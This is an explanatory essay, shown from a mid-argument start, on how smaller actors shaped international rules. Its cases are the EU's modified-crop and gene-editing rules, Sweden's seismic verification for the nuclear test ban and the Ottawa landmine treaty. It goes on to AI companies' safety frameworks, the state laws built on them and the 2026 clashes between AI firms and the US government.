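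But the panel faulted the moratorium only for causing delay and rejected the other charges against it. The Oakland Institute, a campaigning think tank, noted that the complainants had never challenged Europe's biosafety law itself. Europe could therefore keep its approval system and promise to run it faster. Approvals had resumed in 2004, while the case was still pending, so the complaint may have achieved more than the ruling did. New European laws on labelling and tracing modified food had also just come into force, which made approvals easier to defend at home.

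In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, and a month later it and the European Union suspended the request. By December 2010 the EU reported 34 authorisations since the panel was set up, while the United States complained that there had been none since August, according to WTO (2010). USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) still objects to "undue delays" and notes that the EU had authorised only two products so far that year. Three months later the EU replied that the ruling did not cover its approval system, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026). Member states had again failed to produce a clear majority for or against several modified crops. The Commission can authorise crops itself in such cases, and had just authorised three.

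Europe imports genetically modified crops, including a great deal of soya for livestock feed, but its farmers grow very little modified produce themselves. The only modified crop approved for planting is an insect-resistant maize, and since 2015 EU member states have been able to ban the cultivation of even approved crops without having to show that they are unsafe.

### Planting for other people's markets

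UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, reports that the United States argued in its first submission to the panel that Europe's moratorium had led some developing countries to restrict trade in modified crops and hold back research. As a complainant, the United States had reason to argue this, and African decisions are hard to attribute to Europe alone. Zambia refused American maize during a food shortage in 2002, partly because officials doubted that it was safe to eat and partly because they feared that modified plants would spread and endanger exports to Europe. Either worry might have been enough. South Africa, which also sells food to Europe, has planted modified crops since the 1990s.

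The exporters' own decisions provide better evidence. For more than a decade, Argentina generally approved a new modified crop for planting only if Europe had already accepted it. In 2004 Monsanto, the American company that dominated modified seeds, shelved a wheat that tolerated its weedkiller. No regulator had rejected it, but North American growers feared that customers in Europe and Japan would stop buying from them. Bradford's Brussels effect explains Argentina's policy quite well, but the preferences of foreign millers and shoppers influenced Monsanto's decision at least as much as any law did.

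Modified crops kept spreading anyway. ISAAA (2020) put the world total at 191.7 million hectares in 2018, nearly five times the figure for 1999, with 54 percent of it in developing countries. In Brazil, a court had blocked modified soya, but farmers in the south planted seed smuggled in from Argentina, and in 2003 the government legalised the sale of a harvest it could not realistically destroy. The technology's leaders had more effect on Brazil's rules by making seed that farmers wanted than on Europe's by litigation. Their success was mostly in soya, maize and cotton, which are made into animal feed, oil and cloth, while almost all of the world's wheat and rice remained unmodified.

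### Europe's rules on gene editing

Newer tools such as CRISPR can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding a gene from another species. In March 2018, the US Department of Agriculture announced that it would not regulate gene-edited plants that conventional breeding could have produced. That July, the European Union's highest court ruled that the EU's strict law on genetically modified organisms also applied to gene-edited plants.

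On 17 June 2026, the Union adopted a regulation that relaxes its rules for some gene-edited plants. The regulation entered into force in July, but the old rules continue to apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories. Plants with a few changes that could have arisen through conventional breeding will be exempt from most of the law on genetically modified organisms, though seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use them. Plants with more extensive changes will still need a risk assessment and an authorisation, and member states may ban their cultivation. Edited farm animals and microorganisms have no easier route to authorisation, according to Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture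 in the EU*.

The easier category also excludes any plant edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide. In James's figures for 1999, practically every hectare of modified crops in the world had one or both of those traits. Europe has relaxed its rules for gene editing, but not for the traits on which the leading exporters built their business.

European politicians gave competition as a reason for the change. The European Parliament's press release *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) lists less dependence on imports and more competitive farmers among the benefits. The member who steered the law through said Parliament had chosen "innovation, competitiveness, and food security", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. Competing crops, including low-gluten wheat and drought-tolerant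 maize, are already available or well advanced outside the Union, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026).

But stated motives are weak evidence of cause, and this law had plenty of support within Europe. European farm organisations wanted crops that need less pesticide and survive drought, and would have wanted them regardless of what American growers planted. The scientific case for treating an edited plant like a conventionally bred one with the same change doesn't depend on foreign competition either. Competition from abroad probably brought the law forward by some years, but it didn't give exporters a role in drafting it. An American seed company will still need authorisation under the strict rules to sell edited, weedkiller-tolerant maize in Europe.

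## Arms rules led by states without the largest arsenals

Countries that grew no genetically modified crops could still refuse imports of them. Sweden and Canada had nothing comparable to withhold when they tried to write rules about weapons. Sweden wanted to end nuclear testing, which only a few powerful states were doing, and it became expert in detecting violations of a ban. Canada wanted to abolish anti-personnel landmines, a cheap weapon that the countries with the largest armies meant to keep. It gathered a coalition and went ahead without those countries.

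### How to tell a nuclear test from an earthquake

Sweden worked on its own nuclear weapon after 1945, dropped the idea during the 1960s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because nobody could reliably check for them. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union refused to admit any. NZPA-Reuter's *Swedish Disarmament Bid* describes how Sweden tried to get around this dispute by inviting scientists from countries such as Japan, India and Canada to compare ways of detecting tests from a distance.

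Seismic stations record small movements of the ground, and seismologists compare the different waves from an event to judge whether it was an earthquake or an underground explosion. Both produce compression waves, which arrive first and push rock back and forth along their direction of travel, and slower waves that shake the rock from side to side or roll along the surface. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction at once, so most of its energy goes into compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces far more sideways movement. If the compression waves are strong and the surface waves unusually weak, the event was probably an explosion. Depth is another clue, because many earthquakes start tens or hundreds of kilometres down, far below any hole that people can drill.

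Small nuclear tests are harder to detect because wind, traffic and the sea constantly shake the ground. An array of seismometers connected to one computer reduces this problem. The computer shifts each recording to allow for the time a wave takes to cross the array, then adds them together. With 25 instruments, the signal becomes 25 times as large, but random noise only about five times. Norway opened an array of this size in 1985, and other countries copied its design.

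### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1976 Sweden formally proposed that the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a standing group of seismologists, and the conference agreed that July. The Group of Scientific Experts included members from both sides of the Cold War. Swedes chaired it for all twenty years, first Ulf Ericsson and then Ola Dahlman. Dahlman spent his whole career at Sweden's defence research institute, according to the Asan Institute's *Asan Plenum*. The group's scientific secretary was Frode Ringdal of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology centre, although Norway was only an observer at the conference.

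*Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) says there was "little or no political appetite" for a full test ban at the time and credits the group with keeping the idea alive. The experts worked out how countries could check a ban if they ever agreed on one. Their first report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than fifty stations. Each station would send out basic details of every signal it detected, such as its arrival time and strength. International data centres would combine these details to locate each event, and countries could ask for the full recording of anything suspicious. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that this design became the basis of today's monitoring system.

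The group then tested the design in three large trials. In the first, in 1984, stations in more than thirty countries exchanged summaries over the network that weather services use. The summaries were enough to locate events, but they contained only a few numbers and were poor evidence of what caused the events. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings, and stations did so on a large scale in the second trial, in 1991. The trials also showed that coverage was thin outside Europe and North America. In the third, which Ringdal (1996) dates to January 1995, stations sent data to a single centre near Washington while diplomats were negotiating the treaty.

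The conference had told those diplomats to take the group's work into account, as the mandate published by the Acronym Institute shows. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 337 monitoring facilities, of which 303 had been certified by late 2021. Besides seismic stations, they include instruments that detect the sound of explosions in the sea and the air, and others that detect radioactive particles and gas, because seismic waves can't show whether an explosion was nuclear. Ringdal wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of these methods, largely thanks to the group. He had been its secretary throughout, so he is not a neutral judge, but the later network resembles the 1978 design, which supports his claim.

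Swedish influence was mostly confined to monitoring, and the nuclear powers decided the larger questions. The treaty bans explosions of any size because France and the United States accepted this in August 1995, after nuclear states had spent years seeking exceptions for small ones. The United States also paid for much of the science. Ringdal and his co-authors report that it had spent about $450 million on seismic detection research by 1970, and its defence research agency financed Norway's arrays, which it could use to listen for Soviet tests. Sweden and Norway probably never led the United States in seismology, but they had enough expertise to be useful, and both sides of the Cold War were willing to work under a Swedish chair.

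### Why the test ban is not in force

Britain, Russia and China insisted that the treaty take effect only after 44 named states with nuclear technology had ratified it. India, one of the 44, objected. The Geneva conference works by consensus, so the talks ended in August 1996 without an agreed text. Supporters took the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) calls this an unusual ending, because the conference normally adopted such treaties itself. Evidently, states other than Drezner's great powers can also change forums.

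Changing forums did not secure all the ratifications the treaty needs. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Any one of these nine can keep the treaty from taking effect.

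The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents argued that it would make the American arsenal harder to modernise and that other countries would cheat undetected. The second argument is much weaker now, because the monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was tiny for a nuclear weapon. The Senate has not voted again. Sweden could use its expertise to answer a technical objection, but that gave senators who disliked the treaty for other reasons no incentive to change their minds.

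States have nevertheless behaved almost as if the ban were in force. They carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996, and only North Korea has tested a weapon this century. The treaty deserves some of the credit, though it's hard to say how much. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the negotiations began. The United States had also tested more than any other country, so a freeze would preserve its advantage.

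That restraint now looks less secure. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied any such plan, and no American test had followed by September 2026. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Seismology may not settle the accusation, because a small enough explosion can go undetected.

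### The landmine ban

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it, and it can still harm civilians decades after a war. In the mid-1990s, states discussed limits on mines under a United Nations weapons convention that required consensus. The armies that relied on mines would not accept a ban, and the talks produced only modest restrictions. Campaigners had formed a coalition, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, by 1992, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Land Mines* says they grew disenchanted with the United Nations process.

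In October 1996 Canada invited fifty sympathetic states to a conference in Ottawa. At its end, Foreign Minister Lloyd Axworthy challenged them to return in fourteen months and sign a ban that nobody had yet negotiated, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Austria wrote the draft. Norway, Belgium, Mexico, South Africa and several other states joined Canada and Austria in a core group that promoted it around the world.

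This coalition cared much less about checking compliance than the seismologists had. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention* describes a meeting on verification that Germany held in April 1997. Some states thought a ban would be ineffective without detailed checks. Others replied that the treaty was mainly humanitarian and that a clear prohibition mattered most. The second view largely prevailed, and the treaty relies on states to report on themselves and to ask one another for explanations. The campaigners do much of the remaining checking through their annual report, Landmine Monitor.

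At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, the United States, the world's strongest military power, asked for an exception for Korea, a delay of several years and the freedom to leave the treaty during a war. It also wanted to keep the small mines that protected its anti-tank mines from enemy soldiers. American officials argued that these mines posed little danger to civilians because, unlike most other countries' mines, they destroyed themselves after a set time. The other states refused the changes, and the United States could not veto the text because the conference could adopt it by a two-thirds vote.

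The United States then declined to sign, as did Russia and China. In December 1997, 122 other countries signed in Ottawa, and the treaty took effect fifteen months later. Members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, though many have needed extensions for clearance.

### What the ban achieved without the main powers

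According to Global Rift, 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total. More than fifty countries once made mines, and by the mid-2020s only about a dozen still did or kept the right to. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured about 25 people a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013.

The effect on countries that stayed out of the treaty is harder to measure. Global Rift writes that even the major holdouts largely avoided using mines for years, but Russia used them in Chechnya. The United States is a better example. It has barely used mines since 1991, and in 2014 it adopted most of the treaty's rules as its own policy everywhere except Korea. The treaty doesn't fully explain this restraint, since the United States had already stopped exporting mines in 1992. Later presidents also reversed the 2014 policy easily. Landmine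 Monitor (2025) criticises American transfers of mines to Ukraine as a breach of the 1992 export moratorium.

In 2025 the Mine Ban Treaty began to lose members for the first time. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave, citing changes in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Hermon and Siekierski (2026), in *Executive Summary*. Poland's withdrawal was the last of the five to take effect, on 20 February 2026. The five governments want to be able to slow a Russian attack with mines, which Russia would use against them. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that mines would help much, and points to minefields that modern equipment breached within hours.

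Ukraine is still a member but says it has suspended the treaty until the war ends. The treaty doesn't allow this, because it forbids mines "under any circumstances" and a member at war can't leave until the fighting is over. The five others could withdraw legally because they were at peace, as a speaker explained at UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025). Ukraine is claiming much the same wartime freedom that the United States asked for in Oslo and the coalition refused.

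Casualties have also risen, but not because of the withdrawals. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. Half of them were in either Myanmar, which never joined the treaty and is fighting a civil war, or Syria, where people are returning to mined land. The study behind the article also found that Russia, Ukraine, North Korea and Iran had recently laid mines. Lebanon has joined the treaty, which now has 162 members.

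Russia was not one of Finnemore and Sikkink's "critical states" for most members of the Ottawa treaty, since a country such as Mozambique gained from clearing its own minefields whatever Russia did. Russia was critical for its neighbours, at least once they began to expect an invasion. But Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty. Norway helped to found it, which may have made leaving more embarrassing, and its border with Russia is short and remote.

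### Expertise, coalitions and access to AI models

The test ban's supporters got a text that every major nuclear power helped negotiate, and those powers have mostly followed it, but it is still not legally binding. Canada's coalition had a binding treaty within two and a half years of the Ottawa conference because it went ahead without the states with some of the largest stocks of mines. That choice had serious consequences when one of those states invaded its neighbour.

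Canada's approach to banning landmines would be hard to repeat for frontier AI. Well over a hundred countries had mines to destroy, so a treaty without the three biggest military powers still removed tens of millions of weapons. But most frontier models come from companies in the United States and China. A ban that neither country joined would leave nearly all frontier development unaffected, though its members could still set conditions for models sold in their own markets.

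Sweden's approach looks more promising for governments that want influence without building frontier models, and Britain is trying something like it with its AI Security Institute. But AI development is harder to monitor from outside than nuclear testing. A nuclear explosion in the Russian Arctic shakes the ground in Norway whether or not Russia agrees to be monitored, but a data centre emits no comparable signal when a company trains a model or tests it for dangerous abilities. Outsiders can examine a model once it is on sale. Before then, they need either a law that compels the company to give them access or voluntary access, which the company can restrict. Seismologists also had decades of recorded explosions to learn from, while researchers still disagree about which tests show that an AI model is dangerous.

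The test ban has the same weakness where it depends on access. Stations outside North Korea could detect its explosions without its permission. The treaty also provides for inspectors to visit suspicious sites, as the United States had wanted in the 1960s, but those visits cannot begin until all nine states whose ratification is still required have ratified.

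## How AI companies came to publish safety frameworks

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. No company had published one in August 2023, but twelve had by March 2025, including all the best-known American developers. Anthropic published the first, and it often cites the ones that followed as evidence that its "race to the top" works. Anthropic has an interest in that claim, but there is enough of a public record to check it.

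### One threshold and the safeguards it triggers

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes one of the policy's thresholds. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To check for this, Anthropic has run trials of how much a model helps novices and tested how well the model can do some of the work of acquiring a pathogen.

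A model that reaches this threshold needs safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Programs called classifiers screen conversations and block those that would help someone build such a weapon. The company must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for laboratories, which match precautions to danger much as the NIH guidelines did in 1976.

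In May 2025 Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold. Anthropic had not established that the model was over it.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement for the British government, Anthropic promised that if the safeguards were not ready, it would pause the scaling of its models, delay their release, or both. The company called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

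### From an evaluator's idea to a promise in Seoul

The idea of publishing safety frameworks came from ARC Evals, now called METR, which built no frontier models. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says a developer's policy should state which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue development, which protections it needs before then, and how it will test for early warning signs. The developer should also be prepared to pause if the protections aren't ready in time, and let outsiders check whether it keeps its commitments. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted AI development halted and to people who thought it too early to worry, since a developer would stop only if tests showed danger.

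METR, then called ARC Evals, published its description on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic published its policy. But Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the broader framework and inspiring the company's approach.

Politicians were already discussing responsible scaling, and METR's page cited statements by a California state senator and by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. That September, Donelan asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. Her request covered nine areas, starting with "responsible capability scaling". The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* explains that under this approach a company would say in advance which risks it was monitoring and at what level of danger it would slow down or pause.

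Six companies published replies on 27 October. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) judged none of them close to adequate. It came from MIRI, a research institute that wants an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The two reviewers both ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest and Meta lowest. Only Anthropic had a finished scaling policy. OpenAI had promised one, and Meta had disputed parts of the request.

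In December OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework, which grades a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and would continue developing one only if that risk was high or below.

Google DeepMind announced its own framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The sixteen included Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Under the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company must set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it will stay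 within them. If safeguards cannot keep the risk below a threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty.

### How much was Anthropic's doing?

The strongest evidence for Anthropic's influence comes from OpenAI, which published its framework three months after Anthropic's. The framework recognised other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. Credit from a rival is stronger evidence than a company's own account of its influence. But OpenAI had other reasons to act. Just before the Bletchley summit, it had announced in *Frontier risk and preparedness* that it was working on such a policy, and it described the framework as one way of meeting pledges it had made to the White House that July.

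Outside influence on Google DeepMind's framework is less clear. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the framework followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", which was the British government's term for the idea. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company planned to discuss the framework in Seoul the following week.

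The later frameworks look much like Anthropic's. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, all include safeguards on released models, eleven include protection for model weights, and nine set capability thresholds. Some of the thresholds are even worded much like Anthropic's. OpenAI's current "high" level for biological and chemical weapons also concerns novices with basic relevant training, and Microsoft's gives people with a scientific or technical education as an example. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. That is plausible, but a company that had read only METR's five points or the Seoul text would have produced much the same structure.

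The dates after Seoul are clearer evidence of government influence. Only three companies had published a framework by the time of the summit, and the other nine did so afterwards. Meta published in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic and days before the French summit. It could have copied Anthropic at any time in between, but the main change was that it had promised two governments a framework by a fixed date.

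Some companies promised governments a safety framework but did not publish one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six such signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks companies' promises, found just after the deadline that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept theirs. The number of published frameworks then stopped growing. METR still counted twelve in December 2025, and Williams and Freund gave the same total in March 2026.

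Anthropic played much the same part as Let's Encrypt did in the dispute over certificates. It showed that a company could adopt the practice and stay in business, which must have made Donelan's request harder to dismiss as unrealistic. Most of the other companies adopted it only after governments had asked them to, and no government had Apple's power to shut out those that refused.

Anthropic did not have a capability lead in September 2023 either. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable model on the market. METR needed a serious developer to try out its idea, because a company's promise to stop means little unless it is building something dangerous enough to stop. Anthropic was close enough to the frontier to qualify. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have gone first if Anthropic had not existed, but METR and the British government would still have been asking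 them to.

### How California and New York made frameworks a legal duty

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that did not. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts to suggest an alternative.

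Their report led to SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) describes the bill as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. A large frontier developer must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and what it does about models that reach them. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

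The legislators behind SB 53 acknowledged that it built on company practice. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of safety rules and cases, reproduces their finding that major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice". But they wrote that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient, so the law mostly adds legal consequences. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, and the law firm ZwillGen warns that misleading statements may also bring civil liability.

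But the law leaves the framework's contents largely to the company. It doesn't set the level of any threshold or require a developer to stop when a model passes one. A company can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why.

Anthropic supported SB 53 early, though it would have preferred a federal law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. OpenAI and Meta mildly supported it but warned against each state having its own rules. Industry lobby groups opposed it, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that state AI laws could be unconstitutional. Anthropic's success is weak evidence of its influence, because the bill required something that Anthropic and its main rivals already did, and California had been trying to regulate frontier models before Anthropic endorsed any such bill.

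New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The original text barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After lobbying by the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul asked for changes, and she signed the bill in December on the understanding that legislators would replace much of it with text based on California's law. The changes removed the ban on risky releases but kept the duty to publish and follow a framework. New York also kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, which is shorter than California's usual 15 days.

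Much the same happened elsewhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think tank's comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest had failed and that more modest ones, which mirrored existing industry practice, had become law. That practice had given legislators a basis for bills they could pass, and company lobbying had helped to remove stricter requirements. Anthropic contributed to that practice, but a stricter bill that it gave qualified support in 2024, and that other leading developers opposed, did not become law.

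### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3.0, which leaves out this wording.

The new version lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. As Williams and Freund explain, the first list is fairly modest and includes keeping the ASL-3 safeguards. The second contains the more expensive measures, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights. Anthropic will adopt those only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead over them. It also promises to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

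Two new documents are meant to make up for the change. One, a Risk Report due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the company decided to go ahead. It also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significant additional risks. The other lists safety goals with dates, and Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments.

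Anthropic mainly argued that it couldn't keep the world safe by pausing alone, because less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, since doing so could have forced it into very costly measures or a pause. Firstpost also quotes the company as saying that government policy had shifted towards "prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth".

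People had foreseen the first problem in 2023. METR suggested in its original description that a developer might continue if its rivals would not stop, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had an exception for extreme emergencies, and the second version widened it to cover a competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. So the promise was always conditional, but Williams and Freund point out that many people had taken it as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them.

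Anthropic's reasoning also casts doubt on the idea of a race to the top. In 2023 the company hoped that if other frontier developers adopted its policy, they would compete to solve safety problems. Eleven other companies had frameworks by 2026, but Anthropic still thought its rivals would keep developing AI if it stopped, so it evidently doubted that its example had led them to accept the more demanding commitments.

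Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it must get outside review of its Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances. They added that if the problem is that companies can't stop alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for laws that would make everyone stop.

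Williams and Freund ended up more favourable to the change because they saw only three options. Anthropic could keep its promise to pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and later use the exception, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk. Or it could drop the promise and say so. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and thought the third option was at least honest. This is a good argument against keeping a promise that nobody means to honour, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic put so little in its place. Williams and Freund suggest easy additions, such as a minimum budget for the safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of highly capable models.

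Others were less forgiving. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, is quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* as saying the change showed that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode", because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. His view carries some weight because METR had originally proposed the idea of safety frameworks. In July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a group that campaigns on AI risk, urged Anthropic to reverse changes made in version 3.0. It also found that companies' frameworks generally had "weak teeth", even after five leading developers had published fuller ones as legal deadlines approached.

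### Publishing a policy and being bound by it

Companies were much more willing to publish a framework than to be bound by one. Every signatory in Seoul promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. By December 2025, according to METR, nine of the twelve published frameworks included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. So twelve of the twenty signatories had no published rule for when they would stop building a model. Some of the eight rules are also loose enough to leave the decision with the company.

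California and New York have since required large developers to publish frameworks, and under California's SB 53 a company can be penalised for ignoring its own. This is a real constraint, but the company chooses which commitments to write down. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so removing a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy may not change what a court could enforce. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026.

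Still, a framework can change what a company does without forcing it to stop. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that might be over the threshold, so the company had them working when it released Claude Opus 4. They needed classifiers, tighter security and the cooperation of many teams. Anthropic kept the safeguards after it rewrote the policy. Unlike a long pause, they did not require it to let its competitors get ahead.

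## The leading American AI companies and their government in 2026

At the start of 2026, Anthropic had as strong a claim as any AI company to be heard by the US government. Its Claude models were among the most capable in the world, and Claude was the first frontier model to run on the US military's classified networks. By the end of February, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

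### The Pentagon rejects Anthropic's conditions

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write AI contracts that allowed any lawful use, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop both restrictions.

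The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to forbid a lawful operation, because elected leaders and military commanders answer for it. Officials also said they had no plans for either use. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough to choose targets alone and that surveillance law had not kept up with the technology. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to both points in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published that June. He wrote that AI could infer intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available information, and that automated drones might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would object to. Both sides had a point. Few people would want a software company to decide how a country fights, but the Pentagon was demanding permission for things it said it did not intend to do.

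Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic refused to give way. Trump then told agencies to stop using its products, with six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage American systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work the same day. It accepted the "lawful use" wording but said the deal still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

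Anthropic kept its conditions and lost the Pentagon as a customer. While Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks, the Pentagon had to accept Anthropic's terms or do without one. Once rivals had models that were nearly as good, the Pentagon could buy from them instead.

### Models withdrawn on government orders

The administration initially wanted no restrictions on AI models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Trump told officials in his first order on the subject, in January 2025, to end the previous administration's measures to regulate advanced models. The AI Action Plan that followed in July described AI as a race with China that a hands-off policy would help America win.

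Anthropic's own technology helped to change that in spring 2026, when its Claude Mythos Preview model showed how much damage a hacker could do with a frontier model. Amodei wrote that it had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". A new executive order then asked companies to voluntarily let the government examine their top models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that this did not create a licensing requirement.

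Amodei wanted more than this. In his essay of 10 June, he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that independent experts test each one for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government would be able to block a model if the tests showed unacceptable risk. He also asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

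Two days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials thought its capabilities resembled those that had led to the action against Anthropic. This was formally a request, but after what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI probably felt it had to comply.

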